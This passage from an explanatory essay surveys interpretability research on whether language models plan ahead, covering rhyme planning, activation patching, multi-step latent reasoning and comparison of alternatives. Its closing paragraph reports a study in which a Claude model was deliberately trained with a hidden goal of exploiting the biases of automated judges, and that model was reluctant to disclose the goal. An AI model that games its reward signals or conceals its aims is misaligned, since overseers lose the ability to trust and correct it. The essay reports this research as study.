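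They then used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. They ran each model on a line ending in one word, such as "fright", and replaced the activations at one position with those from a line ending in another, such as "fear". In one successful case, the second line ended with "someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer:

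| Model | Patch at the first line's last word (%) | Patch at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only the patch at the line break is good evidence of a plan. Replacing the activations for "fright" is close to changing the input, so it would also work on a model that attends back to "fright" when it generates the rhyme. The line break has no rhyme of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier words. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B store this information, but it has almost no effect on their output, so they pass the test for representing a future step but fail, at this position, the test for using it.

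In Gemma-3-27B, the patch at the last word stops changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as the patch at the line break starts to change it. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Patching the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, while replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63 percent. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at that layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs.

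### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes and added it to the activations at the end of a first line. This steered every model towards the new rhyme, but in most it worked well only at the last word, where the model looking back at that word would explain the result. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

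Their better evidence comes from the words before the rhyme. They took couplets the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete the remaining fragment. If the earlier words had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should find a suitable last word without seeing the first line. Every model did this more often than chance. For example, when they steered Gemma2 9B from "wing" towards words like "light", it changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in golden light", and "bathed in golden" already suggests the last word.

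This kind of preparation might begin only a few words before the end of the line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme forward, and these usually affected the choice of words only late in the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that larger Qwen-3 models sometimes activated a feature for "night" just before writing "in the night", but seldom prepared a whole line. When they steered the models towards a new rhyme, the rewritten line made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original line did. However, they left the first line in place, where the models could still attend to it, and this may have hidden a small effect.

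Planning was clearer over a distance of one word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only models with 14 billion parameters or more reliably chose the right article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In smaller models, making the same kind of feature five times stronger corrected many of the mistakes.

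Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training might encourage so little planning because, in pretraining, the model predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. If it wrongly predicts "a", the next step still supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which could increase the pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models that had been further trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with this suggestion but doesn't isolate the cause. Developers of language-model agents often use reinforcement learning, so studies of pretrained models may underestimate how much those agents plan.

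### How many steps without writing?

A rhyme shows that a model can plan toward a word, but not how long a chain of reasoning it can complete without writing it out. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured this with a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central point, and the model has to name the first stop on the path that ends at a given target. Nothing near the center reveals the answer, so the model has to follow the connections.

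Models were trained on puzzles of a single length, with only their final answers checked. A small transformer learned to solve three-step puzzles, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve five-step ones. GPT-5.4, which couldn't be trained, solved seven-step puzzles after a few examples in its prompt. Models taught to write out their reasoning solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

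This limit applies mainly to what models discover during training. Models trained on shorter puzzles could solve some with up to eight steps, although training directly on puzzles with six or more had failed. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. Ordinary training data contains such mixtures, so experiments that train on a single puzzle length probably understate what a language model can learn. The limit seems to rise slowly with newer models. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 managed five steps, one more than GPT-4o.

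A model writing out its reasoning may not yet represent the answer it will reach. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to read the final answer from a model's activations at each point in its reasoning. When the task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50 percent until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to about 95 percent, even though the whole list was in the prompt. On general-knowledge questions, the probe often did better than chance from the start, but it was usually less accurate than the model was when answering without reasoning, so the early signal looks more like an initial guess than a worked-out plan.

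*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that models plan only a short distance ahead. When models generated random samples, their activations predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones, though the predictions improved as the sequence grew.

### Are the alternatives compared?

In the carrot poem, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The model therefore had two candidate endings, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked out the line each would require and chose the better line. It could have favored "rabbit" only because the mention of carrots makes that word more likely.

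Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives without using probes. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much one code $A$ reveals about another code $B$:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The result is zero if the codes are unrelated. In the experiments, models kept some information about correct continuations they didn't use, and the amount depended on the task and the quality of the model. This is more encouraging than Sion's failure to read the unchosen path from a model's activations. But the result is an average over many inputs, and a model can store an alternative without evaluating it.

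The path puzzle doesn't require comparing paths either. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it usually starts at the target and works back to the center, so it can ignore the other paths.

Developers can train a model to do something closer to a comparison. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) presents a training method that makes a model compute several hidden steps ahead before it outputs a token. For example, if a Sudoku cell could hold 1 or 3, and a later cell can only hold 3, looking ahead shows that the first cell must hold 1. This training raised accuracy on full-size Sudoku from 15 to 35 percent, and the hidden steps seemed to represent several possible states at once. However, the designers added the look-ahead deliberately.

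### A rhyme and a goal

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B both represent an upcoming rhyme and use it, so they pass the first two of the four tests. The evidence that language models compare alternatives is suggestive at best. The fourth test requires the model to have an objective of its own, and a planned rhyme is very little evidence either way.

The "green" experiment does not establish that the model runs a general search. The model did find a new route as soon as the researchers changed its target, much as a general search would, but they replaced the chosen word directly and bypassed the standard for choosing it. A search that still required a rhyme would have rejected "green". Steering the model towards a different rhyme sound does change the standard, and the model then chooses different words. However, that standard comes from the poem's first line, and a new first line replaces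 it.

Text prediction alone also explains rhyme planning. Poets often choose their rhymes in advance, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict the middle of the line better. Like the small regressions that transformers can fit to their input, such planning helps the model predict the current text without giving it a preference for one state of the world over another. A model pursuing a goal would keep the same target across different prompts and find new ways to reach it, even when prompted to do something else.

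Anthropic describes a case that comes closer to showing internal planning. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated judges used in training by catering to their known biases. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it in the model's activations. Finding these features doesn't show that the model uses them to compare plans.
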